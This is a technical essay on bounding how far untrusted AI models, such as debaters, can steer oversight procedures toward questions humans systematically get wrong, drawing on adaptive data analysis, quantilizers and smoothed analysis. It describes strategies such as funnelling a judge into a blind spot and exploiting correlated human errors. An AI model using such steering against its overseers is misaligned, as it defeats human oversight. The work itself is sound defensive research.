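# Bounding how far untrusted AI models can steer which questions human overseers are asked

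## What does it mean for a model to steer the questions humans are asked?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Many proposed solutions use human attention sparingly by asking a person only a few questions. A fixed set of rules, called the oversight procedure, determines which questions are asked and how the answers are used to reward, correct or block the AI system. The overseer trusts these rules but not the AI models whose outputs feed into them. An untrusted model is one that may act against the overseer's aims. In many procedures, the outputs of untrusted models help determine which questions the person is asked. Steering is a model's influence on that selection, and it matters because people judge some questions much better than others.

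### Why a human sees so few questions

Suppose a model writes a large pull request, a bundle of proposed changes to a program. An expert could spend hours reading every line, and even that may not be enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, notes that human judges may be unable to tell from reading code whether or how it will run. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from social science, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project. Such a project involves many small decisions with several defensible options, and some unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished product very hard to judge as a whole.

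Debate is one of the main proposals for getting around this. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. All the possible arguments and counterarguments form a tree far too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows a single path through it. The hope is that two strong opponents choose the path so well that its end is evidence about the whole tree. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. In recursive versions, the debaters break a claim into smaller claims, pick one, and repeat until a person can judge what remains. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could go for the pull request.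 The reviewing debater alleges that a function returns a wrong value, the coding debater traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one call to a library, and the dispute narrows to which version of the library runs in production. The judge can look up the version without having to understand the rest.

Letting a debater choose the question can greatly reduce how much a judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits the judge reads. In their cross-examination game, one debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate in a logical circuit, and her opponent, Bob, points to one gate that he says is wrong. For a circuit of *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to identify Bob's gate and three more to check it, which comes to 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. The verdict then depends on a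 single check of a gate that Bob chose, and the theorem assumes that this check is always correct.

### How models influence the selection

Protocols differ in who picks the next claim. In cross-examination, Bob, the challenger, picks it. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob draws a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how Alice has divided up the original claim and which parts she says are true. In prover-estimator debate, the prover picks which of its own sub-claims to pursue after the estimator has assigned a probability to each. Whoever writes the claims also influences which questions humans are asked.

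A debater can steer which question the judge is asked even when an honest opponent makes every choice. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the task of counting primes. Alice states how many primes lie in a range and in each half of it, Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they repeat this on the disputed half until one number is left, which the judge tests. In an example not from their paper, Alice claims there are 32 primes from 0 to 127, when there are 31, because she has decided in advance to count 91 as prime. She reports 18 primes from 0 to 63, which is correct, and 14 from 64 to 127, where there are 13. Bob has to dispute the upper half, since he would lose a dispute about the lower one. At each later halving, Alice again puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91, so she determines all seven of Bob's choices, and the judge has to decide whether 91 is prime. It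 is 7 × 13, but it is easy to mistake for a prime, and Alice wins if the judge makes that mistake.

This problem arises when the judge has blind spots. It cannot occur in the 2018 paper's own analysis, where the judge is an algorithm that tests for primes without error.

### The human oracle and its errors

Theorists usually model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to each question sent to it. Li and colleagues note that all earlier theoretical work on debate did so, and in their own version each question has one fixed yes-or-no answer. People are less consistent than that. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, therefore writes the human oracle as

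H : X → ΔY

where X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. For each question, H gives the probability of each answer that a person might return. Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 debate paper, was chief scientist of UK AISI when he wrote this, and in 2026 he co-founded the research nonprofit Resolution.

Asking more people corrects random errors but not systematic ones. If each person has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and 101 people answer independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more people makes it worse. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out what a developer would have to show to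 rely on debate. They expect random errors to average out during training and worry about the systematic ones. Assuming independence is also generous, because the biases of human judges are highly correlated across time and between judges, according to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of the institute's research agenda.

The error set E is the set of questions that humans get wrong in this systematic way. Irving does not define "wrong" for an oracle with random answers, but a natural reading is that the oracle's most likely answer is wrong, so asking again does not help.

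E is clearly not empty. In experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.61%, but more than two in five of their answers were still wrong. Those questions required expertise, so we can't use this error rate to estimate how often people would err on the much smaller claims at the end of a recursive debate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight.

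Irving's proposal is to assume that the errors are few without assuming that anyone knows where they are. Humans, he supposes, are wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from some distribution μ. In symbols,

Pr[x ∈ E] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

Here μ is the baseline distribution, and the probability on the left is the error share, which is exactly ε in the worst case the assumption allows. Irving wants assumptions about people that are sensible in advance, testable by experiment and useful in proofs. This assumption is much weaker than supposing that human errors are purely random, but it is hard to say whether anyone could measure ε.

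### The gap between two distributions

The assumption leaves μ unspecified, and Irving points out at least two candidates. One is a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive. The other is the induced distribution, meaning the questions that reach humans when trained debaters choose what to ask. He calls the two "super different". Debaters might concentrate their queries on an alien distribution, made up mostly of the small fraction of questions that humans get wrong. People could then answer 99.9% of ordinary questions correctly and still get nearly all of the debaters' questions wrong.

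Suppose there are 1,000,000 possible questions, all equally likely under μ, and humans answer 1,000 of them wrongly. A random question has a 0.1% chance of being in this error set. A model that knows the error set and can ask any question can choose one from it every time, a thousandfold increase, even though humans have not become worse at answering.

A procedure can also fall between these extremes, for example by drawing *k* questions at random from μ and letting the model pick one. The model can pick a bad question unless all *k* draws miss the error set, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. If ε = 0.001, this is just under 1% for ten questions and about 63% for a thousand. The harm a model can do with a given error set therefore depends heavily on how much choice the procedure gives it.

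Real models will not know the error set exactly, but relying on their ignorance would be unwise. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes scalable oversight as most challenging when the oversight signal has systematic errors and the model is smart enough to learn to exploit them. The model does not need to plan this. Debate training rewards winning, so if a false claim wins more often when the debate ends in the error set, training will strengthen whatever habits lead there. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Human judges with a stable set of blind spots look rather like a Go opponent of fixed strength. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that a Go program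 trained against one such opponent learns bad habits that beat it, and then loses horribly to a strong player.

A model that does act against its overseers is worse still. Learning theory typically guarantees success except in an ε-fraction of cases, and it treats those failures as occurring at random according to the data. In a 2025 post on its alignment agenda, UK AISI observes that in the worst case for safety, the model can strategically control where the failures occur.

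One might try to escape by measuring errors against the induced distribution from the start. Buhl and colleagues in effect do this, since their safety case requires good human answers "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". The assumption then bears directly on the questions that count. It also becomes much harder to support. Irving notes that the induced distribution is always known, in the sense that one can read it off the behaviour of the trained debaters, whereas the natural one may not be. Yet a sample of the debaters' questions does not reveal which of them humans get wrong, and further training can shift the distribution after someone has tested it. Evidence about ordinary questions is easier to collect, but it says little about the debaters' questions unless something limits how far they can stray from the ordinary ones. (The symbol μ has another use in the 2025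 prover-estimator paper, where it stands for the distribution of the top-level questions that debates start from. A guarantee that holds on average over starting questions puts no limit on where the debates end.)

### Steering and persuasion

A model can also persuade a person to give a wrong answer without changing the question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Michael and colleagues on consultancy, where a single AI system or person argues for one answer in front of a human judge. Many of the judge's errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Steering instead changes which question is asked and leaves the person's answer to each question as it was, mistakes included. Anthropic compares a model under flawed oversight to a student who learns to write answers that a less intelligent teacher will mark as correct,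 but a model that steers is more like a student who gets to choose the exam questions.

Whether a model is steering depends in practice on what counts as the question. UK AISI includes among systematic errors the possibility of reliable ways to "jailbreak" humans, meaning inputs that predictably mislead them. The cleanest definition lets *x* contain everything the person sees, including arguments and wording. A text that reliably misleads people then belongs to the error set, and a model that produces it is steering. The drawback is that manipulative texts are rare among the questions people normally receive, so a natural μ gives them almost no weight and a small ε gives little assurance about them. A bound on steering also takes H as fixed, so it does not cover influence through other channels, such as months of agreeable answers that change H by making a judge careless.

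UK AISI lists the steering problem as open. In its complexity theory agenda, it asks whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could prevent queries to the human oracle that exploit systematic human bias. The 2025 post asks more generally for a protocol that stops the prover from consulting humans on an adversarially chosen sub-distribution of questions, even when nobody knows where the errors are. Irving sketches one possible remedy, in which a debater may overrule a limited share of the human's answers, but he leaves open which distribution that share should be measured over.

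Suppose human overseers are wrong on an ε-fraction of a question distribution μ, and call the questions they get wrong the error set. A model's power to steer is then how large it can make the probability that a given oversight procedure asks the human a question from the error set. If the procedure draws its questions from μ and the model has no influence on the selection, this probability is at most ε. If the model can choose the question freely, the probability can be 1. A bound on steering would have to hold for every error set of the permitted size, since the overseer cannot list the questions in it and the model perhaps can.

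## What does adaptive data analysis bound, and how?

Adaptive data analysis studies what people can validly conclude from a dataset when they choose each question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. The problem resembles steering because such an analyst can end up, by design or by accident, with one of the few questions on which the dataset is misleading. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) began the general theory by letting the analyst choose questions in any way. The main theorems bound how much more often this analyst reaches a misleading question than someone who has to choose before seeing any answers.

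### The analyst and the mechanism

Theorists describe adaptive data analysis as a game between an analyst and a mechanism. The analyst wants to learn about a population, modeled as a probability distribution P over possible data points. The mechanism is a trusted algorithm that holds a dataset S of *n* random points from P, and the analyst can access S only through it. In each of *m* rounds, the analyst uses all the answers so far to choose a query, and the mechanism answers it. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) lets the analyst choose P at the start, so the analyst may know the population perfectly but still not know which *n* points were drawn.

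The simplest queries are for the population average of a function with values between 0 and 1, such as the share of people who have a disease. A mechanism is (α, β)-accurate if, for every analyst, all *m* of its answers are within α of the population averages with probability at least 1 − β. The mechanism has no direct access to P, so an obvious strategy is to report the average over its *n* data points.

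This works well for queries that the analyst fixes in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the sample average is off by more than α is at most 2e^(−2α²n). For 10,000 points and a tolerance of five percentage points, that bound is about 4 × 10⁻²². Even across a million such queries, the chance of any error that large is below 10⁻¹⁵.

### How earlier answers spoil later ones

The same strategy can fail on the second question when queries are adaptive. Smith's (2017) survey of the field, *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describes a first query whose average encodes the entire dataset in its low-order digits. The analyst decodes the dataset, then asks what share of the population matches any point in it. The sample average is 1, but in a large and varied population the true share is close to 0.

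That query is contrived, but Smith also gives a more natural example. Each data point has many yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label, all determined by coin flips. The analyst asks, for each feature, how often it matches the label. By luck, some features match slightly more than half the time in this sample. The analyst keeps those, uses their vote to predict the label, and asks how often the prediction is right. Smith puts the reported accuracy at 55% when the number of queries is a tenth of the number of data points, and at 67% when the two are equal. On fresh data, the accuracy is 50%.

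Smith does not derive these figures, but a rough calculation for large *n* gives similar ones. The analyst keeps about *m*/2 features, whose accuracy on the sample exceeds 50% by about 0.4/√n on average. These edges are small, but they all favour the labels of the same *n* points, so at a typical point in the sample the vote leans towards the right label by about 0.56√(m/n) standard deviations. The vote is then right about 57% of the time for *m* = *n*/10 and 71% for *m* = *n*. In 1983, the statistician David Freedman described a similar effect in regressions that used only the variables an earlier test on the same data had selected.

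Analysts often guard against overfitting by setting aside a holdout set, data that they use only for checking. A holdout set stops working once the checks influence later choices. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training points, 10,000 holdout points and 10,000 attributes of pure noise. The analyst kept only variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier from 500 of them. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The same problem occurs in machine learning competitions. The team noted in its founding paper on adaptive data analysis that final scores on unused data often reveal that entrants had overfitted to the test set behind the public leaderboard.

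Using fresh data for every query would solve the problem, but it splits *n* data points among *m* queries, leaving only *n*/*m* for each. Answering each query with its average over the whole dataset needs no less data in the worst case. Bassily and colleagues explain that the sample required to keep the error below α grows roughly like *m*/α² for adaptive queries, compared with log(*m*)/α² for queries fixed in advance. Limiting what the answers reveal about the dataset can reduce the sample required for adaptive queries.

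### Description length

The simplest approach limits the number of possible histories of outputs the analyst can have seen. Suppose that for every fixed history of earlier outputs, step *i* of the analysis fails with probability at most βᵢ over the random draw of the dataset. Failure can be any event, such as a sample average that differs from the true average by more than α. In practice, the history depends on the same dataset. If the earlier outputs fit into *k* bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, so the step fails with probability at most 2ᵏβᵢ.

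Dwork and colleagues prove this in one line. For each history *y*, let R(*y*) be the set of datasets on which the next step fails after that history, so that Pr[S ∈ R(y)] ≤ βᵢ. Let A(S) be the history that S actually produces. Whenever S lies in R(A(S)), it lies in R(*y*) for at least one of the 2ᵏ histories, so

Pr[S ∈ R(A(S))] ≤ Σ Pr[S ∈ R(y)] ≤ 2ᵏβᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the histories. The proof never assumes that the data points are independent, so the bound holds for any distribution of datasets. It also covers an analyst who flips coins, because one can apply it separately to each outcome of the coins.

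The factor 2ᵏ is the best possible in general, as a small example (not from the paper) shows. Let the dataset be a string of random bits and the history its first *k* bits. Suppose the next step fails if the dataset begins with the history followed by *j* zeros. For any fixed history, this has probability 2^−(k+j). The actual history always matches the start of the dataset, so the real failure probability is 2⁻ʲ, which is exactly 2ᵏ times larger.

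The bound is more useful when βᵢ is smaller to begin with. For 10,000 points and a tolerance of five percentage points, 40 bits of earlier output raise the failure probability from 4 × 10⁻²² to at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is still negligible. Beyond 71 bits, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no protection. In Smith's example with 1,000 features and 10,000 points, the analyst uses only whether each feature beat 50%, which is one bit per feature and 1,000 bits in total. With that many bits, the theorem rules out only errors above about 19 percentage points, while the vote's reported accuracy is too high by five to seven points.

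The bound depends on the number of possible histories, which can be small even when the messages are long. The SparseValidate mechanism relies on this, since a long sequence of yes-or-no answers has a short description when very few of them are yes.

### Max-information

Counting histories treats every bit of output alike, whether or not it reveals anything about the dataset. In their holdout paper, Dwork and colleagues introduced a measure of what the output reveals. The max-information between the dataset S and the output Y, written I∞(S; Y), is the smallest *k* for which

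Pr[S = s | Y = y] ≤ 2ᵏ · Pr[S = s]

for every possible dataset *s* and output *y*. If it is 3 bits, no output can make any dataset more than eight times as likely as it was before. By Bayes' rule the measure is symmetric, so it also limits how much learning the dataset can raise the probability of an output.

To see why this controls overfitting, write S⊗Y for a pair in which the dataset and the output come from separate, independent draws. This corresponds to an analyst whose choices rest on somebody else's sample. Let O be any set of bad pairs, such as those in which the output leads to a query that misleads on that dataset. Each pair (*s*, *y*) has probability Pr[S = s | Y = y] · Pr[Y = y], which is at most 2ᵏ times its probability under independence. Adding up the pairs in O gives

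Pr[(S, Y) ∈ O] ≤ 2ᵏ · Pr[S⊗Y ∈ O].

The exact measure is often too strict, because a single freak output can make it huge. Suppose a dataset consists of 100 random bits and the mechanism outputs "yes" if it equals one particular string and "no" otherwise. A yes raises the probability of that string from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1, so this one-bit output has a max-information of 100 bits, even though a yes almost never comes. The β-approximate max-information is therefore the smallest *k* for which every event O satisfies

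Pr[(S, Y) ∈ O] ≤ 2ᵏ · Pr[S⊗Y ∈ O] + β.

If the bad event has probability at most βᵢ for every fixed output, the right-hand side is at most 2ᵏβᵢ + β.

Shannon's mutual information, the more familiar measure, does not give this kind of protection, because it is an average. Dwork and colleagues point out that with *k* bits of mutual information, an event whose probability under independence is *p* can have probability as high as *k*/(2 log₂(1/*p*)). For an event with *p* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, one bit of mutual information could therefore allow a probability of 1/200, while one bit of max-information limits the probability to at most 2⁻⁹⁹.

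*Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) turns the bound into a correction for significance tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Suppose a researcher chooses a test after seeing an output with 0.01-approximate max-information of 3 bits, and wants at most a 5% chance of a false discovery. The researcher should announce a discovery only if the p-value is at most (0.05 − 0.01)/2³, or 0.005.

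Two properties make max-information usable over many steps. The first is that it cannot rise under post-processing, meaning any further computation on the output Y without access to the dataset S. If we fix the computation's random choices, every event about S and the final result is also an event about S and Y, so the bound for Y already applies. Averaging over the random choices leaves the bound unchanged.

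Adaptive composition means running a sequence of analyses on the same data, each of which can depend on earlier outputs. Their bounds, in bits, add up. In the exact case, an output *y*₁ multiplies the probability of any dataset by at most 2^k₁, and a later output *y*₂ multiplies the updated probability by at most 2^k₂, so together they multiply it by at most 2^(k₁+k₂). Dwork and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which the β terms add up too. The argument requires the bound on the later step to hold for every distribution of datasets, because the earlier output has already changed which datasets are likely.

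### Differential privacy

Differential privacy comes from another field, the protection of personal data. It limits how much any one person's record can affect what a mechanism outputs. A mechanism M is (η, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *s* and *s*′ that differ in one data point and any set T of outputs,

Pr[M(s) ∈ T] ≤ e^η · Pr[M(s′) ∈ T] + δ.

This is pure differential privacy if δ = 0 and approximate differential privacy if δ > 0. The probabilities come from the mechanism's own random choices, so a private mechanism must use randomness to produce useful output.

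The standard way to do this is to add noise to each answer. Changing one of *n* points moves an average of values between 0 and 1 by at most 1/*n*. Suppose the mechanism adds Laplace noise with scale 1/(ηn). The probability density of this noise falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, so shifting it by 1/*n* changes it by a factor of at most e^η at every point, which is what pure η-differential privacy requires. With 10,000 points and η = 0.1, the typical noise is about a tenth of a percentage point.

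Privacy also survives post-processing, which matters because nobody knows how the analyst chooses queries. If the analyst sees the data only through private answers, any query the analyst chooses is also the output of a private procedure. Learning theorists had long known that stable algorithms, whose output changes little when one input changes, do not overfit. But according to the founding paper, the older notions of stability did not survive post-processing, so a stable mechanism guaranteed nothing about an arbitrary analyst's queries.

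Over several adaptive steps, the privacy parameters add up at worst. For many steps with small η, a sharper theorem does much better. It allows *m* steps that are each (η, δ)-private a total privacy parameter of

√(2m ln(1/δ′)) · η + mη(e^η − 1),

in exchange for a total δ of mδ + δ′, where the user picks δ′. For 10,000 steps with η = 0.001, simple addition gives a total of 10, while the sharper theorem with δ′ set to one in a million gives about 0.54.

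Bassily and colleagues give a short proof that privacy limits overfitting on average. Let *q* be the query that the analyst ends up with, and suppose the whole process leading to it is (η, δ)-private. Pick one data point *x*ᵢ and imagine replacing it with a fresh point before the analysis begins. By privacy, the replacement hardly changes which query the analyst is likely to arrive at. But if the analysis never used *x*ᵢ, then *x*ᵢ is just another random member of the population, and the expected value of *q*(*x*ᵢ) is the population average of *q*. Doing this for every point gives

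E[q(S)] ≤ e^η · E[q(P)] + δ ≤ E[q(P)] + e^η − 1 + δ,

where *q*(S) is the sample average and *q*(P) the population average. The last step uses the fact that *q*(P) is at most 1. The same argument works in the other direction. With η = 0.05 and a negligible δ, the query overstates or understates the truth by at most 5.1 percentage points on average.

An average can hide rare disasters, so the theory also needs bounds that hold with high probability. The main theorem of Bassily and colleagues provides them. Roughly, if a mechanism is private with η about α and a small enough δ, and its answers are within α of the sample averages, then with high probability its answers are also within a constant multiple of α of the population averages. Oddly, adding noise therefore makes the answers more accurate. To answer *m* adaptive queries to within α, a mechanism that adds noise needs a sample that grows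 roughly like √m/α², whereas plain sample averages need *m*/α², so for 10,000 queries the factor that depends on *m* is 100 instead of 10,000.

Smith's noise features show why adding noise to the answers helps. The mechanism Smith describes adds random noise to each answer with a standard deviation of about m^(1/4)/√n, which is between five and six percentage points for m = 1,000 queries and n = 10,000 data points. The lucky features beat 50% by less than half a percentage point on average, so the analyst can barely tell them from the unlucky ones. A vote among the features that look good therefore no longer fits the sample much better than it fits the population.

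### How far max-information unifies the other two

A bound on description length implies a bound on max-information, but with an extra term. Dwork and colleagues prove that a *k*-bit output has β-approximate max-information of at most

k + log₂(1/β)

bits, for any β > 0. To see where the extra term comes from, call an output rare if its probability is at most β/2ᵏ. There are at most 2ᵏ outputs, so the rare ones together have probability at most β. Knowing the dataset can raise the probability of any other output to at most 1, from more than β/2ᵏ, which is a factor of less than 2ᵏ/β. By Bayes' rule, such an output raises the probability of any dataset by less than the same factor.

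Going through max-information weakens the bound from 2ᵏβᵢ to 2√(2ᵏβᵢ), once the two terms are balanced. For 40 bits and 10,000 points, the guarantee weakens from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 4 × 10⁻⁵. Smith avoids this loss with a related measure, expected log-distortion. To compute it, one finds the largest factor by which each output raises the probability of any dataset, averages these factors over the outputs, and takes the logarithm. Rare outputs carry little weight in this average. For a *k*-bit output the measure is at most *k*, which gives the bound 2ᵏβᵢ with no extra term.

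For pure differential privacy there are two bounds. One holds for any distribution of datasets and puts the exact max-information at no more than

ηn log₂ e

bits. Any dataset can become any other in at most *n* changes of a single point, and each change alters the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^η. The total factor is therefore at most e^(ηn), and its base-2 logarithm is ηn log₂ e. The overall probability of an output is an average over datasets, so learning the dataset cannot raise it by more than this factor either.

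When the *n* points are independent draws from the same population, the β-approximate max-information is at most

log₂ e · (η²n/2 + η√(n ln(2/β)/2)).

For 10,000 points, η = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the general bound is 144 bits and the bound for independent points is 4.6 bits. The second bound is smaller because independent points rarely all push the output in the same direction. Each point can shift the log-probability of an output by at most η, so *n* independent points typically shift it by around η√n in total, well below the worst case of ηn.

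This bound does not always compose, because the points may no longer be independent once an earlier output is known. If every step of an analysis is private, the analyst can avoid this problem by adding up the privacy parameters and then converting the total into max-information.

Since both tools imply bounds on max-information, an analyst can mix steps that have short outputs with steps that satisfy pure differential privacy, in any order, and the total number of bits still bounds the risk. Neither tool implies the other. A single bit that discloses whether a particular person is ill is short but not private, and a private mechanism can release pages of noisy statistics. Rogers and colleagues call the unification partial. They extended the max-information bound to approximate differential privacy, but only for independent samples and with restrictions on the order of the steps.

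### What every guarantee assumes

All of these theorems assume that the dataset is random. The bound on description length and the general bound for pure privacy allow any distribution, even one in which the points depend on each other, but the dataset must still be a random draw from it. If the dataset is fixed, the probability that a given query misleads on it is either 0 or 1. The premise that failure is unlikely after every fixed history then holds only if no history can lead to a misleading query, which already implies the theorem's conclusion.

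The analyst must also see the data only through the mechanism. Smith's definition of accuracy makes no other assumption about how the analyst selects queries. The analyst can know the population and the mechanism's code, and can have unlimited computing power. But an analyst with a leaked copy of the dataset can overfit to it completely, even if the mechanism never outputs anything and so has zero max-information and perfect privacy. The total therefore has to include every other route to the data.

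Neither assumption fits human oversight well. The questions that people get wrong are not a random sample, and a model may have learned about them from sources that the overseer does not control. Applying the theorems to steering therefore starts with deciding what to treat as the random dataset and what the model can learn about it.

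## What would a bound on steering guarantee for questions put to humans?

Overseers could bound steering in two ways. They could cap how far the procedure departs from the baseline distribution, or they could hide some random quantity from the model and limit how much the model learns about it, as adaptive data analysis does with a dataset. No published theorem seems to apply max-information to human oversight, but both kinds of bound follow in a few lines from inequalities proved for other purposes.

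### The density-ratio inequality

Write μ for the baseline distribution and ν for the induced distribution, and suppose that the procedure never makes a question more than 2ᵏ times as likely as the baseline does:

ν(x) ≤ 2ᵏ · μ(x) for every question x.

The smallest factor that works is the density ratio, and its base-2 logarithm is what Dwork and colleagues call the max-divergence. Adding up the questions in the error set E gives

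ν(E) = Σ ν(x) ≤ 2ᵏ · Σ μ(x) = 2ᵏ · μ(E) ≤ 2ᵏε,

where both sums run over E. With ε = 0.001, a limit of 5 bits keeps the probability of a question from the error set below 3.2%. At 10 bits the bound is 102.4%, which is no guarantee at all. In general the protection runs out at log₂(1/ε) bits, so halving the error share buys one more bit of influence.

For example, a trusted program might sort questions into 32 equally common topics, let the model pick a topic, and then draw a question from that topic at random. Each question in the chosen topic becomes 32 times as likely as before, so k = 5. If all the human errors lie in one topic, people get 3.2% of that topic's questions wrong, and a model that can identify that topic will pick it every time. The inequality then holds with equality, so tightening it requires assuming more about where the errors are.

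The proof covers every error set of the permitted size, even if the model has a complete list of the questions in it. The bound also helps with manipulative texts, which people rarely receive. Under a 5-bit limit, texts that make up a billionth of the baseline make up at most 32 billionths of what humans see.

The drawback is that a question with no weight under μ can never reach a human. AI research raises questions that nobody has asked before, so the distribution of questions people normally receive would be a poor baseline for overseeing it. The overseer could instead use the questions that a trusted generator writes about the task at hand, but ε would then have to reflect how well people answer those questions.

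A limit on each word also becomes weak over a long question. If a model helping to write a 100-word question can make each word at most 10% more likely, given the words before it, the ratio for the whole question can reach 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, which is nearly 14 bits. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) makes a similar point about high-dimensional data, where a ratio can be finite but too large to be useful.

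The limit has to follow from the rules of the procedure and hold for every way the model might behave. It also has to hold at each step, given everything that has happened so far. Otherwise a model could behave normally in 31 sessions out of 32 and choose the question freely in the one that matters most. The density ratio across all sessions would be only about 32, but in the important session the model would hit the error set every time.

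An approximate version allows for exceptions:

ν(E) ≤ 2ᵏε + β.

Some procedures need the exceptions because their density ratio is unbounded. Block and Polyanskiy give the example of an adversary whose chosen input receives a small amount of Gaussian noise. The density ratio to a fixed Gaussian baseline grows without limit in the tail. But if the adversary can shift the centre by one standard deviation, the ratio exceeds 32 in only about 0.15% of draws, so the approximate bound holds with k = 5 and β = 0.0015. A small error share does not reduce β. A procedure with β = 0.01 may let the model choose freely once in a hundred times, and that chance alone is ten times an error share of 0.001.

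### Quantilizers

The same inequality underlies quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. A quantilizer ranks a distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share *q*, rather than always taking the action with the highest expected utility. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the work, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of drawing from the original distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times.

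Keeping only the top tenth of a distribution makes any action at most ten times as likely, so the expected value of any non-negative cost can rise at most tenfold. If the actions are questions, and the cost is 1 for a question in the error set and 0 for any other, this is the bound on steering with 2ᵏ = 1/q. A 0.1-quantilizer corresponds to about 3.3 bits and a 0.01-quantilizer to about 6.6.

Quantilizing is also the best attack on a procedure that enforces a density ratio. If the ratio is at most 32, a hostile model does best by ranking questions by how likely the human is to err in its favour, then drawing from the top 1/32 of the baseline. An error set that makes up 0.1% of the baseline falls entirely within that top 1/32 and makes up 3.2% of it.

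MIRI warns that a quantilizer depends strongly on the choice of the original distribution, and that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. An overseer faces both problems, because they must choose a distribution μ and will ask more than one question.

### Asking many questions

Theorists in a field called smoothed analysis already study adversaries who face this limit repeatedly. The field began with algorithms that handle almost every input well but fail on rare, pathological ones. For instance, the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice, but theorists have built inputs that make its common versions take exponential time. Human judges who are right about all but a few questions resemble these algorithms.

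*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) lets an adversary choose a new distribution of inputs in every round, after seeing all earlier inputs and the algorithm's decisions. The only restriction is that no set of inputs may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under the uniform distribution. With 1/σ = 2ᵏ, this is the density-ratio limit with a uniform baseline. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) notes that its results for such adversaries hold for any known baseline.

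Haghtalab and colleagues' main technique is to compare the adversary's inputs with a larger batch of random ones. For each round, they draw somewhat more than 1/σ independent inputs from the baseline. They show that the two processes can be linked so that, with high probability, every input the adversary produces also appears in the random batch. An adaptive model with 5 bits per question is therefore no more dangerous than one that receives a fresh batch of random questions each round and picks the worst. For 100 questions and a 1% chance that the comparison fails, the batch needs about 290 questions per round.

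If the overseer only wants to count wrong answers, a direct argument gives a tighter bound. With k = 5 and ε = 0.001, each question lands in the error set with probability at most 3.2%, whatever came before. Among 100 questions, the expected number from the error set is at most 3.2, and the distribution of that count is no worse than if each question had an independent 3.2% chance. The model may have up to a 96% chance of getting at least one question from the error set asked, but the chance that more than half of the 100 come from it is below 10⁻⁴⁰. The same limit on steering could thus be ample for a procedure that takes a majority over many questions and nearly worthless for one that a single wrong answer can defeat.

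### What plays the part of the hidden dataset

To use max-information, the overseer needs a random quantity to play the part of the dataset. The correspondence with adaptive data analysis is roughly this:

| Adaptive data analysis | Human oversight |
|---|---|
| Random dataset S | The overseer's trusted randomness R |
| Output Y, which may reveal something about S | The model's message Y, which may depend on what it has learned about R |
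| A query that misleads on S | A question in the error set |
| Chance that a query fixed in advance misleads | Chance that a message fixed in advance leads to the error set, at most ε |

Suppose the procedure computes the question from both parts, as x = q(R, Y). Suppose also that for every fixed message *y*, the question q(R, y) lands in the error set with probability at most ε. Let O be the set of pairs (*r*, *y*) for which q(r, y) is in the error set. If the message were independent of R, the pair would fall in O with probability at most ε. If the β-approximate max-information between R and Y is at most *k* bits, the theorem of Dwork and colleagues then gives

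Pr[q(R, Y) ∈ E] ≤ 2ᵏε + β.

The simplest choice for R is the overseer's own coin flips. For example, a numbered list might contain 2²⁰ questions (about a million), of which people get 1,024 wrong. The overseer draws a secret random number R, the model sends a number Y, and the procedure asks question number R + Y, wrapping around to the start of the list if the sum passes the end. If the model has to send Y without knowing anything about R, every question is equally likely to be asked, so the chance of an error is about 0.1%, even if the model knows which questions people get wrong.

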